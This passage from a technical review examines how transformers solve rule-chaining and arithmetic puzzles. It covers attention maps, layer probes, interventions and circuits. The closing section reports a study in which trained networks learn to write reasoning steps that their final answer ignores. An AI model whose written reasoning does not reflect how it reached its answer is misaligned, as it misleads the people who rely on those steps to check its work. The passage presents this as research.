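Any procedure that uses the content of the rules has to separate the five useful statements from the rest. A network that merges A → B with B → C needs the same rules as one that chains them, so a probe that detects useful statements cannot distinguish the two. At most, it can rule out procedures that treat all rules alike, such as counting.

The five statements fit together in only one way, so anyone who knows which statements they are can draw the tree by matching each condition with the rule that concludes it. Part of the structure in such a drawing therefore comes from the person who draws it.

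Without the fact A, none of the four rules can fire and there is no proof, but the rules still link in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-set BERT, which does chain, each condition attends to a rule that concludes it even before that rule has fired. The attention pattern for this chain is therefore the same in every layer, and only the copied truth values change. A map of the links shows which rules could support each other, but not whether the network has proved anything.

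### Matching links and checking them together

A network might also find the links of a chain in parallel and check them all at once. Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, propose this explanation for networks they trained on rule puzzles that consist only of letters and require only modus ponens, the step from "p" and "p implies q" to "q".

One of their strings is Sceynpybpzvscvz. The S marks the start, c is the initial fact and z is the final fact. The letters in between form the six rules e → y, n → p, y → b, p → z, v → s and c → v. Two steps are possible forward from c (c → v and v → s) and two backward from z (p → z and n → p), so the label is True. In Smwomysjkqoggsq, only one step is possible from each end, so the label is False. Both kinds of string have six rules and the same number of letters in each role, so a model can't determine the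 label by counting.

A solver only has to find c → v and then check whether v occurs anywhere else, which is how Pirozelli and Cozman's reference program solves the two-step case.

BERT-style networks were trained from scratch on 900,000 strings, out of more than a trillion possible, with ten runs for each configuration. With a single layer, accuracy rose with the number of attention heads and passed 99 per cent at 48 heads. Among networks with 2 to 6 layers and 1 to 6 heads, 97 per cent of the training runs reached 99 per cent accuracy. A single layer cannot do two lookups in succession, so the single-layer result is good evidence that a network can solve these strings without taking the steps in order.

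In the proposed explanation, each head responds to particular rules in particular places, and the feed-forward block adds up the signals and checks whether they form a valid combination. A naive version with one head per pattern would need 702 heads, 650 of them to detect the possible rules. The networks worked with at most 48 heads, and Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that each head responds to several rules.

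The feed-forward block would then have to store the combinations. For two steps, they count 26 initial facts, 650 possible first rules and 25 possible conditions of the second rule, or 26 × 650 × 25 = 422,500 combinations. A third step multiplies this by 649, to 274,202,500. They give this growth as a reason their networks failed on three-step strings. After up to 10,000 passes through the data, those networks had learned the training strings almost perfectly but did not generalize to new ones.

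The count is probably too high because it includes combinations that do not connect, such as the fact c with the rule e → y. Pirozelli and Cozman include them because they assume the network memorizes invalid combinations too. If the network stored only valid combinations, it would need 26 × 25 = 650 for two steps and 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 for three.

Other transformers, such as Zhang and colleagues' BERT and Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network, have learned deeper problems. Both trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, whereas every string in the three-step experiment needed three steps. Networks also learned little from hard problems alone in Abbe and colleagues' work on cycles and Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on chains. The three-step failure may therefore reflect the training data more than a limit on what a transformer can compute.

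In a second test, Pirozelli and Cozman removed every string containing the letter p from the training data and tested five networks on strings that contained it. The best reached 93 per cent, and they conclude that the networks had not learned a general method. This is weak evidence either way. The letter p can affect only one end of a string, so a network that had memorized combinations of the other 25 letters could often get the label from the other end. A network with a general method might also make mistakes on a new letter because it stores unfamiliar names badly, as Lazić and colleagues found.

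### Attention that goes from rule to rule

The attention maps show most directly how a tree can appear without step-by-step reasoning. Each network learned a different solution, and Pirozelli and Cozman chose two with relatively clear maps. One has three layers with one head each, and its first layer always attends to the third rule in the string, whatever that rule is.

In the string Srfmrtmpaytwybp, the third rule is m → p, and p is the final fact. The second layer attends to that fact, and the third layer attends to the conclusion of f → m, the rule before m → p in the chain. This attention pattern looks like part of a backward proof.

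However, the starting point depends on position, not logic. Four of the six rules are relevant, so the third rule is useful in about two thirds of strings. In the rest, attention goes from one irrelevant rule to its irrelevant neighbour and then to nothing recognizable. The network solves those strings too, so it must have another way of finding the label, which may also produce the answer when the map looks like a proof.

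Removing components gave similar results in another network, which had three layers of four heads and scored 98.9 per cent. It still scored 97.4 per cent without any of the first layer's heads, but removing a single head in the second layer reduced it to chance. Removing the last feed-forward block did the same, as one would expect if that block checks the combination. But the score would also fall to chance if the block did any other essential job, so the matching account remains a plausible hypothesis that nobody has confirmed by intervening on the proposed combinations.

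### Merged rules that look like subtrees

A network that composes rules produces merged rules that each correspond to a connected part of the proof tree. In the chain from A to E, the merged rule A → C covers the first two rules and C → E covers the last two. The resemblance is even closer when rules have several conditions, because the merged rule's conditions are then the whole bottom level of that part of the tree.

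Merging forms its own tree, with A → E at the top, A → C and C → E below it, and the four original rules at the bottom. The proof tree of this chain is a single line. Both trees include the links between neighbouring rules, such as the link from B → C to A → B, so a first-layer attention map could look the same for chaining and merging, and only later layers would differ.

Merging rules could also let a probe read the distance between two predicates. A rule links A to B from the start, a merged rule links A to C after one scan, and others link A to D and E after two. So how soon a link appears depends on how far apart the two predicates are. Such a probe, like those of Zhong and colleagues and Dawes and colleagues, might succeed on a network that never derives the predicates in order. This follows from the procedure, but neither group tested it.

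### Height and surface cues

The height of a predicate in the tree might also correlate with how often it occurs. In RP problems, a predicate that is the conclusion of many rules has more chances to be proved early, so its height should be lower on average than that of a predicate with only one rule. A network that counts occurrences to guess the label would have those counts in its activations, and a probe could use them to estimate heights.

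This is only a hypothesis. Vompa and Tammet measured how well occurrence counts predict the label, not how well they predict height. One of Zhong and colleagues' baselines received only the words of a single statement, so it could use cues inside that statement but not counts across the whole problem. A baseline given the count of every predicate in the problem would test the hypothesis directly.

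### Four procedures on one chain

The table compares predictions, not measurements, for four procedures on the chain from A to E. The predictions are for each procedure in its pure form and assume that each layer allows one scan across the problem.

| Procedure | Attention links | Layer where the answer becomes readable | Do B, C and D register as proved? | Effect of deleting C → D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
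| Chaining | From each rule to the fact or rule that proves its condition | 4 | Yes, in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Answer becomes False; B and C still register, D does not |
| Composition | Between neighbouring rules in layer 1, between merged rules in layer 2 | 2 or 3 | Not necessarily | Answer becomes False; A → C still forms |
| Matching | From the position of the answer to each useful statement | 1, with enough heads | No | Answer becomes False if the network has learned that the remaining combination is incomplete |
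| Rule counting | From the position of the answer to all rules about equally | 1 | No | Answer rarely changes; deleting an irrelevant rule has the same effect |

Deleting a rule can distinguish counting from the other three procedures, but not those three from one another. Clark and colleagues' deletion test therefore showed that their model usually depended on the content of the problem, but it did not show that the model worked through the steps.

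The entry for composition in the fourth column needs a qualification, because a network could apply the fact A to every merged rule as soon as it forms. B, C and D would then all register as proved, but the timing would differ from chaining. The second scan produces A → D and A → E together, so D and E would register in the same layer, whereas a chaining network reaches E one layer after D. Intermediate facts that become readable one after another are therefore stronger evidence for chaining than intermediate facts that are simply readable.

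### Layer readings on Horn problems

Vompa and Tammet took one of these measurements, the layer at which the answer becomes readable, in an eight-layer decoder trained on RP with partner problems, two-way visibility and joint training. The activations rotate from layer to layer, so for each layer they computed the rotation that best maps its activations onto those of the last layer, a method called Procrustes alignment. They then applied the network's output weights to the rotated activations to get the probability that the network would assign to the correct answer if it stopped at that layer.

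They did this for problems of depth 0 to 6, once with rules that all had one condition and once with rules that all had three:

| Reasoning depth | Answer settles, one condition per rule | Answer settles, three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about layer 1 | about layer 2 |
| 4 | about layer 2 | about layer 4 |
| 6 | about layer 3 | about layer 6 |

The layers in the table follow from two reported patterns. With one-condition rules, the answer settled at about the layer given by the base-2 logarithm of the depth, rounded up. With three-condition rules, it settled only at the layer equal to the depth. Settling was judged by the lower quartile of the probabilities, so about three quarters of the problems were at least that far along.

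Composition predicts the first pattern, and chaining predicts the second. The difference makes sense because merging rules with several conditions quickly produces too many long rules. The same network shows both patterns, so its procedure seems to vary with the problem, and there may be no single answer to whether the model chains rules.

The evidence for composition is weaker than the evidence against it on three-condition rules. An early answer could come from a cue that needs no path, such as the arrow counts that seemed to guide Abbe and colleagues' network. The partner problems make such cues less reliable but do not remove them. The depths are also small, so the two predictions are never more than three layers apart.

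Intermediate facts also became readable in Vompa and Tammet's deeper networks. Vompa and Tammet point out that composition alone does not explain this, since merging A → B and B → C into A → C does not prove B. Chaining alone does not explain the results either, because the networks needed many more layers than steps. Composition might account for the large amount of computation, but not for why that computation requires more layers. These mismatches are consistent with their suspicion that the networks mix the two algorithms.

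These measurements come from different networks and different kinds of problem. The apparent conflict might partly disappear if researchers read both the final answer and B, C and D, layer by layer, in the same network and on the same problems.

### Correct answers without tree-like attention

Tree-like attention can appear in a network that does not chain rules, and a network can also solve a tree-structured task without such attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this for balanced brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. In this task, called a Dyck language, each closing bracket must match the last unmatched open bracket, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The nesting forms a tree, which a program normally tracks with a stack of open brackets. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to track brackets this way, with most of their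 attention on the last unmatched one.

Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, such a network can be optimal on strings of every length only if the contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair cancel out. For example, after "[" and a thousand copies of "()", the next bracket must be "]" if it is a closing one. If each pair left a small remainder in the attention output, the thousand remainders would add up and outweigh the contribution of the "[".

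A network can meet this balance condition while spreading its attention evenly over all earlier positions, without focusing on the unmatched bracket. The matched pairs cancel, the unmatched brackets remain, and the feed-forward part works out which one comes last. The feed-forward part has to do more computation, so the general construction gives it six layers instead of the usual two. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

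Two further theorems extend the result. The first is that when a network is nearly optimal on strings of a fixed length, the contributions of matched pairs must still nearly cancel, and the permitted remainder shrinks as the strings get longer. The second is that a sufficiently large random transformer contains, with high probability, a close approximation of any given smaller one. Setting some of the larger transformer's weights to zero exposes this approximation. Two networks that behave differently can therefore share any single weight matrix, so inspecting one matrix cannot identify what a network does.

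Existence proofs do not show what training produces, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but their attention patterns were mostly not stack-like. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer in a particular form.

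On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks with larger violations of the balance condition did worse, and a training penalty that reduced the violations improved accuracy. An attention map does not reveal these violations.

The theorems do not carry over directly to rule puzzles, because brackets with bounded nesting are a much easier problem than Horn deduction. But for both problems, they undermine the inference that a network with the right answers must be using the tree if its attention looks like a tree, and is not using it otherwise. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component in isolation. They explicitly exempt attempts to reconstruct a complete circuit, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for their tree-climbing network.

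### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Interventions are stronger evidence than attention maps, but they can also mislead. Suppose a researcher thinks a network chains rules and that some part of its activations represents "C is proved". She runs the network on two problems, one with the fact A and one without it, then copies that part of the activations from the second run into the first. A chaining program with the same change would answer False to the query E. If the network does too, this supports her hypothesis. The share of such tests in which the network and the program agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

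The right part of the activations is hard to find because a network rarely stores a quantity in a few separate neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the quantity. They swap those coordinates and translate back. The map is normally linear, specifically a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

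- there are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- in each layer, some setting of the activations can produce any given output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the steps of the algorithm in order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If a layer still contains the whole problem, a sufficiently complicated map can do the logic in place of the network, computing whether C is provable and putting the answer into a coordinate. After the swap, the map can translate back into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

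Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models and a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something in a short story. With a flexible map, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models, which could not do the task. With a linear map, accuracy was close to perfect only on a fully trained model. On a different task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent even with a flexible map, probably because the map was too small.

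For rule puzzles, chaining, exact composition and a complete matching table all give the same answers. A flexible map could therefore align the chaining algorithm perfectly with a network that only merges rules. A linear map avoids this, but the test then depends on the assumption that the network encodes provability linearly. Vompa and Tammet cite this dilemma as an obstacle to tracing their own networks with more powerful probes. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided it by using causal scrubbing, in which they replaced an attention head's whole output and trained no map.

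### Tests that separate the four procedures

Rule counting is the easiest of the four procedures to detect, because a network that counts rules gives the same answer to both problems in a partner pair, and the other three procedures do not.

Matching and chaining differ in how they treat new combinations of familiar rules. A researcher could train a network on problems where A → B and B → C both occur often but never together, then test it on problems that contain both. A network that stores combinations would not have stored this one, while a network that applies or merges arbitrary rules should not be affected. This would be a cleaner test than introducing a new letter, because every letter would have appeared in training.

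Telling chaining from composition requires examining the network's activations. One useful difference is that merged rules do not depend on the facts. If two problems have the same rules, but one has the fact A and the other has an unrelated fact in its place, a chaining network's activations for B differ between the problems after layer 1, those for C after layer 2, and those for D after layer 3. In a network that merges first and applies the fact last, the merged rules A → C and C → E are the same in both problems, so the difference should pass from A to the query without going through C.

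Copying activations from one problem to the other would test whether the answer depends on that difference. If a researcher copies everything at the position of C after layer 2, from the problem with the fact A into the one without it, a chaining network should go on to prove D and E, while a purely composing network should not change its answer. The test needs no alignment map because it copies whole activations at one position. A network that uses both procedures would probably change its answer in only some problems. The position of C might also carry information unrelated to the proof of C. Copying at the position of an irrelevant rule would be a suitable control.

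Layer readings distinguish composition from chaining more clearly on longer chains. With 16 one-condition rules in a row, a model that composes rules should reach the answer after about 4 layers, and a model that chains them after 16. This test requires a network with more than 16 layers that was trained on chains of that length, because direct answers get worse beyond the trained depths.

Results from one training run may not hold for the next. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied a different task, in which a text gives an item the same value several times and later gives it a new value once. The correct answer is the latest value, which in every training text was also the rarest. A network could therefore learn to pick either the latest value or the rarest, and its accuracy on such texts would be the same.

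They trained 75 networks, three for each of 25 versions of the data, and all reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. To separate the two rules, they edited the texts so that the old value occurred once and the new one several times, without changing the correct answer. They then measured the share of texts in which the edit moved the network toward the old value, as a preference for rare values would predict. In 13 of the 25 versions, this share differed by more than 0.3 among the three networks. In one version the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, so the first and last networks, each taken alone, would have supported opposite conclusions with high statistical confidence.

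The networks gave up an earlier shortcut, copying whatever stood at a fixed distance from the end, at a point in training that varied much less between runs. Liao and Liang conclude that if the training objective does not distinguish between mechanisms, the data determine when one appears but not which one. The objective cannot distinguish chaining from exact composition on any rule puzzle, because they always give the same answer. In a related case, the order of the training data could decide which of two algorithms Li and colleagues' networks learned for tracking rearranged objects. A test on a single network can therefore identify the procedure that network uses, but a claim about a training method needs several runs.

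## Rule chains in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has learned mostly from ordinary text, so it has probably never seen the correlations that the RP or LP sampler produces and can't have fitted them as BERT did. It may rely on other regularities instead. A model that fails to chain rules within its layers may still do so by writing out the steps.

### Models of about 30 billion parameters on RP and LP

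Vompa and Tammet gave RP and LP problems of depth 0 to 6 to several open models of about 30 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt described forward chaining in words. In one condition, the models had to show their steps in up to 10,000 tokens. In the other, they could output only "provable" or "unprovable".

The accuracy of direct answers fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, on LP from depth 2 onward, and below 70 per cent on RP beyond depth 2. With written reasoning, Qwen 3 (30B) stayed above 90 per cent on both samplers. Some models benefited less, and IBM's Granite did poorly even with written reasoning.

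Vompa and Tammet conclude that the models have learned the logic but can't fit the reasoning into a single pass. Too few layers is probably not the cause, since models of this size have several dozen and the problems need at most six steps. Vompa and Tammet's own, far smaller decoders learned to answer LP problems directly once they had enough layers and were trained jointly on direct and written answers. Ordinary pretraining apparently doesn't teach this skill.

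The higher direct scores on RP may come partly from guessing. The number of rules that conclude the query is a good clue to the label in RP, but in LP its correlation with the label is only 0.090. A model that tends to answer "provable" when many rules lead to the query would gain on RP but almost not at all on LP. RP problems also often have several proofs, which could make them easier for a model that uses the rules. Vompa and Tammet drew this test's problems from the two samplers and mention no partner problems, so the scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

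These scores are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. The variable-update tests of newer models mentioned earlier used inputs far longer than any SimpleLogic problem.

### Adding up numbers without following the variables

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied direct answers on a simpler kind of chain. In a typical problem, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and the model must find c. Each equation after the first combines the previous variable with one number, and the arithmetic is modulo 23. An equation resembles a rule with one condition, but the problems have no distractors, so the solver needs every equation.

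Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five equations. When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, the network correctly answered all new problems of these lengths, 99 per cent of those with six equations and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven. They had removed test problems whose partial calculations occurred in the training data, so the network could not have looked up intermediate results.

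Two experiments indicate that this network did calculate step by step. In the first, researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations and copied activations from the changed run into the original run. When the change altered the value of the second variable, the copied activations affected the answer throughout the later equations. When the new numbers left that value the same, the effect faded between the second and third equations. At that point, the network therefore passes on mainly the second variable's value, not the numbers used to compute it.

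The second experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes up six tokens, and with a window of that size the network failed completely. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the previous equation's result. A network that merged neighbouring equations in pairs would need to look further back in its later layers, so the recovery is good evidence against that kind of parallel shortcut.

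Shuffling the equations in the training problems changed the results. A network trained this way answered all two-step problems correctly, but only 87 per cent of three-step problems and 43 per cent of five-step problems, even when the test problems listed the equations in order. Accuracy depended little on the order at test time and much more on how many equations subtract the variable, as b = 3 − a does. On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92 per cent with no such equation, 20 per cent with one, and 3 to 5 per cent with two or more. Guessing among 23 values gives about 4 per cent.

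Lin and colleagues explain this by a shortcut that chains the numbers directly. For the first example, the network can compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 without working out which variable feeds into which equation, because addition gives the same total in any order. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but b is now −5, so the correct value of c is −1, which wraps around to 22.

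The task is a version of the ring machine described earlier, with 23 places, where subtracting a variable acts as a reversal. An exact parallel shortcut would therefore have to count, for each number, how many later equations flip its sign. Chaining the numbers omits that count. Shuffling the equations makes the count much harder, because a network has to follow the variables to find which equations come later.

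Chaining numbers does not explain all the results, however. Lin and colleagues started from the pretrained weights of a 24-layer GPT-2 and doubled the number of distinct calculation patterns. Accuracy on five-step problems in forward order was then 97 per cent with two subtracted variables and 89 per cent with three, although direct chaining gets nearly all of these wrong. With four, accuracy fell to 25 per cent. Each equation after the first subtracts its variable with a probability of one quarter, so only about one in 256 five-step training problems has four. The failure looks more like that of Liu and colleagues' half-learned parity circuits, which failed on rare counts, than like a missing count. With ten times as many five-step patterns, accuracy on problems with four subtracted variables rose to 47 per cent.

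Lin and colleagues then asked four pretrained models from 2024 for direct answers to three-step problems, and excluded any response that contained written steps. All four did much worse as the number of subtracted variables grew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of them, on problems stated in everyday language, and for the GPT-2 trained on shuffled equations.

| Model | Order of statements | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
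|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | Forward | 100 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | Reverse | 100 | 73 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Forward | 94 | 47 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 93 | 33 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98 | 79 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reverse | 91 | 67 | 5 |

Length alone doesn't explain the drop, since GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The similarity to GPT-2 suggests, as Lin and colleagues conclude, that the pretrained models also rely on chaining numbers. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2 because they had no access to the two closed models' activations and compared only the errors. A model that only chained numbers would also miss almost every problem with one subtracted variable, but Claude got 79 per cent of them right in forward order. The paper's title is therefore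 too sweeping for these results, and the success of its own network on ordered equations also counts against the title.

The contrast between ordered and shuffled training matters more for rule puzzles than the arithmetic does. SimpleLogic problems list their rules in random order and add many irrelevant ones, so a network has to find the next rule before it can apply it. The network that calculated step by step never had to do this. Lin and colleagues used only decoders that read from left to right, and this may explain part of the difficulty with shuffled equations, since Vompa and Tammet's decoders did better when they could see text in both directions.

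### A circuit for a single rule

In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) give pretrained models a problem that requires them to find the right rule. The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. After four or six solved examples in the prompt, the models write a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true."

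They analysed the models just before the first word of the proof. This setting falls between a direct answer and written reasoning. The model goes on to write steps, but to start the proof with A, it must already have used its layers to find the rule for C, look up the facts about A and B, and choose between the two.

To locate the components that do this, they ran the same prompt with the question changed from C to E, which makes D the right first word. They then copied the output of one attention head from the changed run into the original run and measured how far the prediction moved toward D. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, only a few heads had a large effect. They fall into four groups, listed here from earlier to later layers:

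- Rule-locating heads work at the position of the queried variable. One in layer 19 gives more than 85 per cent of its attention to the conclusion of the queried rule.
- Mover heads copy the information gathered there to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts. One in layer 26 puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the sentence with the right fact.
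- Decision heads attend to the variable that should come first in the proof. One in layer 30 gives it more than 80 per cent of its attention.

The attention percentages alone would be little better evidence than the attention-based recovery of proof trees in LLaMA, but Hong and colleagues also tested the proposed roles by intervention. Although swapping the two rules in the prompt leaves the answer unchanged, it should misdirect a head that finds a rule by its position. When they copied in these heads' rule-finding signals from the swapped prompt, the rule-locating heads had the largest effect on the answer. When they swapped the truth values of the facts, the fact-processing heads had the largest effect.

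They then kept only 13 heads running normally and fixed every other head to its activations for the changed question. The 13 heads restored 94 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right first word. On this scale, 100 per cent is normal behaviour and −100 per cent means that the model prefers the answer to the changed question just as strongly. The score fell to −97 per cent without the rule-locating heads, −40 without the mover heads, 17 without the fact-processing heads and −111 without the decision heads, so the circuit needs all four groups.

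This is much stronger evidence of orderly rule use in a pretrained model than an attention map or a probe. But it covers only one rule application, so like Hou and colleagues' shallow trees, it can't distinguish chaining from composition. Hong and colleagues describe the heads as working in sequence without merging steps, but these steps are stages of applying one rule, not successive rules in a chain. They list longer chains among the tests they have yet to run.

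The larger model, Gemma-2-27B, also seems somewhat less sequential. Some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly, without going through the decision heads, and other heads respond to the words "and" and "or". The analysis of this model is partial because of the computation required.

Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the same task. These were almost perfectly accurate, while the pretrained models wrote a correct proof in 70 to 86 per cent of cases. The small networks mixed the stages together, and part of the answer was already readable after the second layer, whereas the pretrained models did little until they had read the question. A circuit found in a small trained network is therefore a poor guide to how a pretrained model solves the same problem.

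Gemma-2-9B and the third model, Mistral-7B, reused their rule-locating and decision heads later in the proof, when they had to write down the rule. If this holds for longer proofs, a model that writes one step per line needs only a small circuit that it can apply repeatedly. That would help explain why Qwen 3, by writing out its steps, solved problems that models answering directly failed to solve.

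### Written steps that the answer ignores

A written derivation looks like chaining whether or not the model uses it to reach the answer. The gap in scores between answering with a derivation and answering directly is some evidence that models do use it. A model that did not use the written text would score about the same with and without it, so Qwen 3's written answers on deeper LP problems must depend on that text in some way. They might depend on the extra computation that more tokens allow, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which used commas as working memory. On the shallowest problems, where direct answers do better, the model might not use the written steps to reach its answer.

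Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how such decorative reasoning can arise. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch to evaluate expressions modulo 97 in two steps. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19 and then 96. The training data contained random errors. A wrong number sometimes replaced one of the first two numbers in the problem and, with a separate probability, the first number in the written step. The final answer stayed correct.

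To test whether the answer depends on the written step, they replaced 18 with a random number and let the network finish. A network that reasons step by step calculates its answer from the new number, while one that skips the step still answers 96 because it works from the original problem. Both give the same output on error-free examples, so they cannot be distinguished by whether their steps are correct and consistent.

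When the written steps contained few errors, the networks reasoned stepwise, even though skipping the steps would have worked just as well on error-free data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler calculations, since finding the answer takes one operation from the written step and two from the original problem. When they made the original problem even harder, the networks kept using the written steps at higher error rates. Once errors in the steps passed a threshold, which depended on the errors in the problems, the networks abruptly began to ignore the steps.

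The reason is clear from one of their settings, which had errors in 1 per cent of problems and 10 per cent of written steps. Using the written step gives the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, and going back to the problem gives it about 99 per cent. The network first learned to use the step, then went through a phase of almost random answers whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and ended up ignoring the step. When both error rates were 10 per cent, it stayed in the middle phase. Longer training can therefore make written steps less faithful, although the timing varied between runs.

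On a rule puzzle, a similar model would write "A, so B, so C" but take its answer from a cue in the problem, such as the number of rules. The same intervention would expose this, by replacing a derived predicate in the written proof and checking whether the answer changes. The arithmetic study shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it does not show that large pretrained models behave this way. Its networks wrote only one intermediate step and, unlike many current models, were not trained with reinforcement learning.

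The steps a model uses can still be wrong. Vompa and Tammet checked the derivations their RP-trained decoders wrote for LP problems and counted the predicates derived without support and those the model should have derived but missed. Unsupported predicates were more common until Vompa and Tammet added partner problems to the training data. Their basic decoder, trained only on written derivations, scored 95.4 per cent on RP and 81.1 per cent on LP, so accuracy also falls with written reasoning when the sampler changes. Adding partner problems raised the LP score to 94.5 per cent.

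A model can reach the right answer through an unsupported step. If it wrongly treats C as proved and uses it to derive D, the label True is still correct when D has another proof. Training that rewards only the final answer then reinforces the bad step along with the good ones. Vompa and Tammet suggest that this is why further training with rewards did not improve their decoders' transfer to other samplers.
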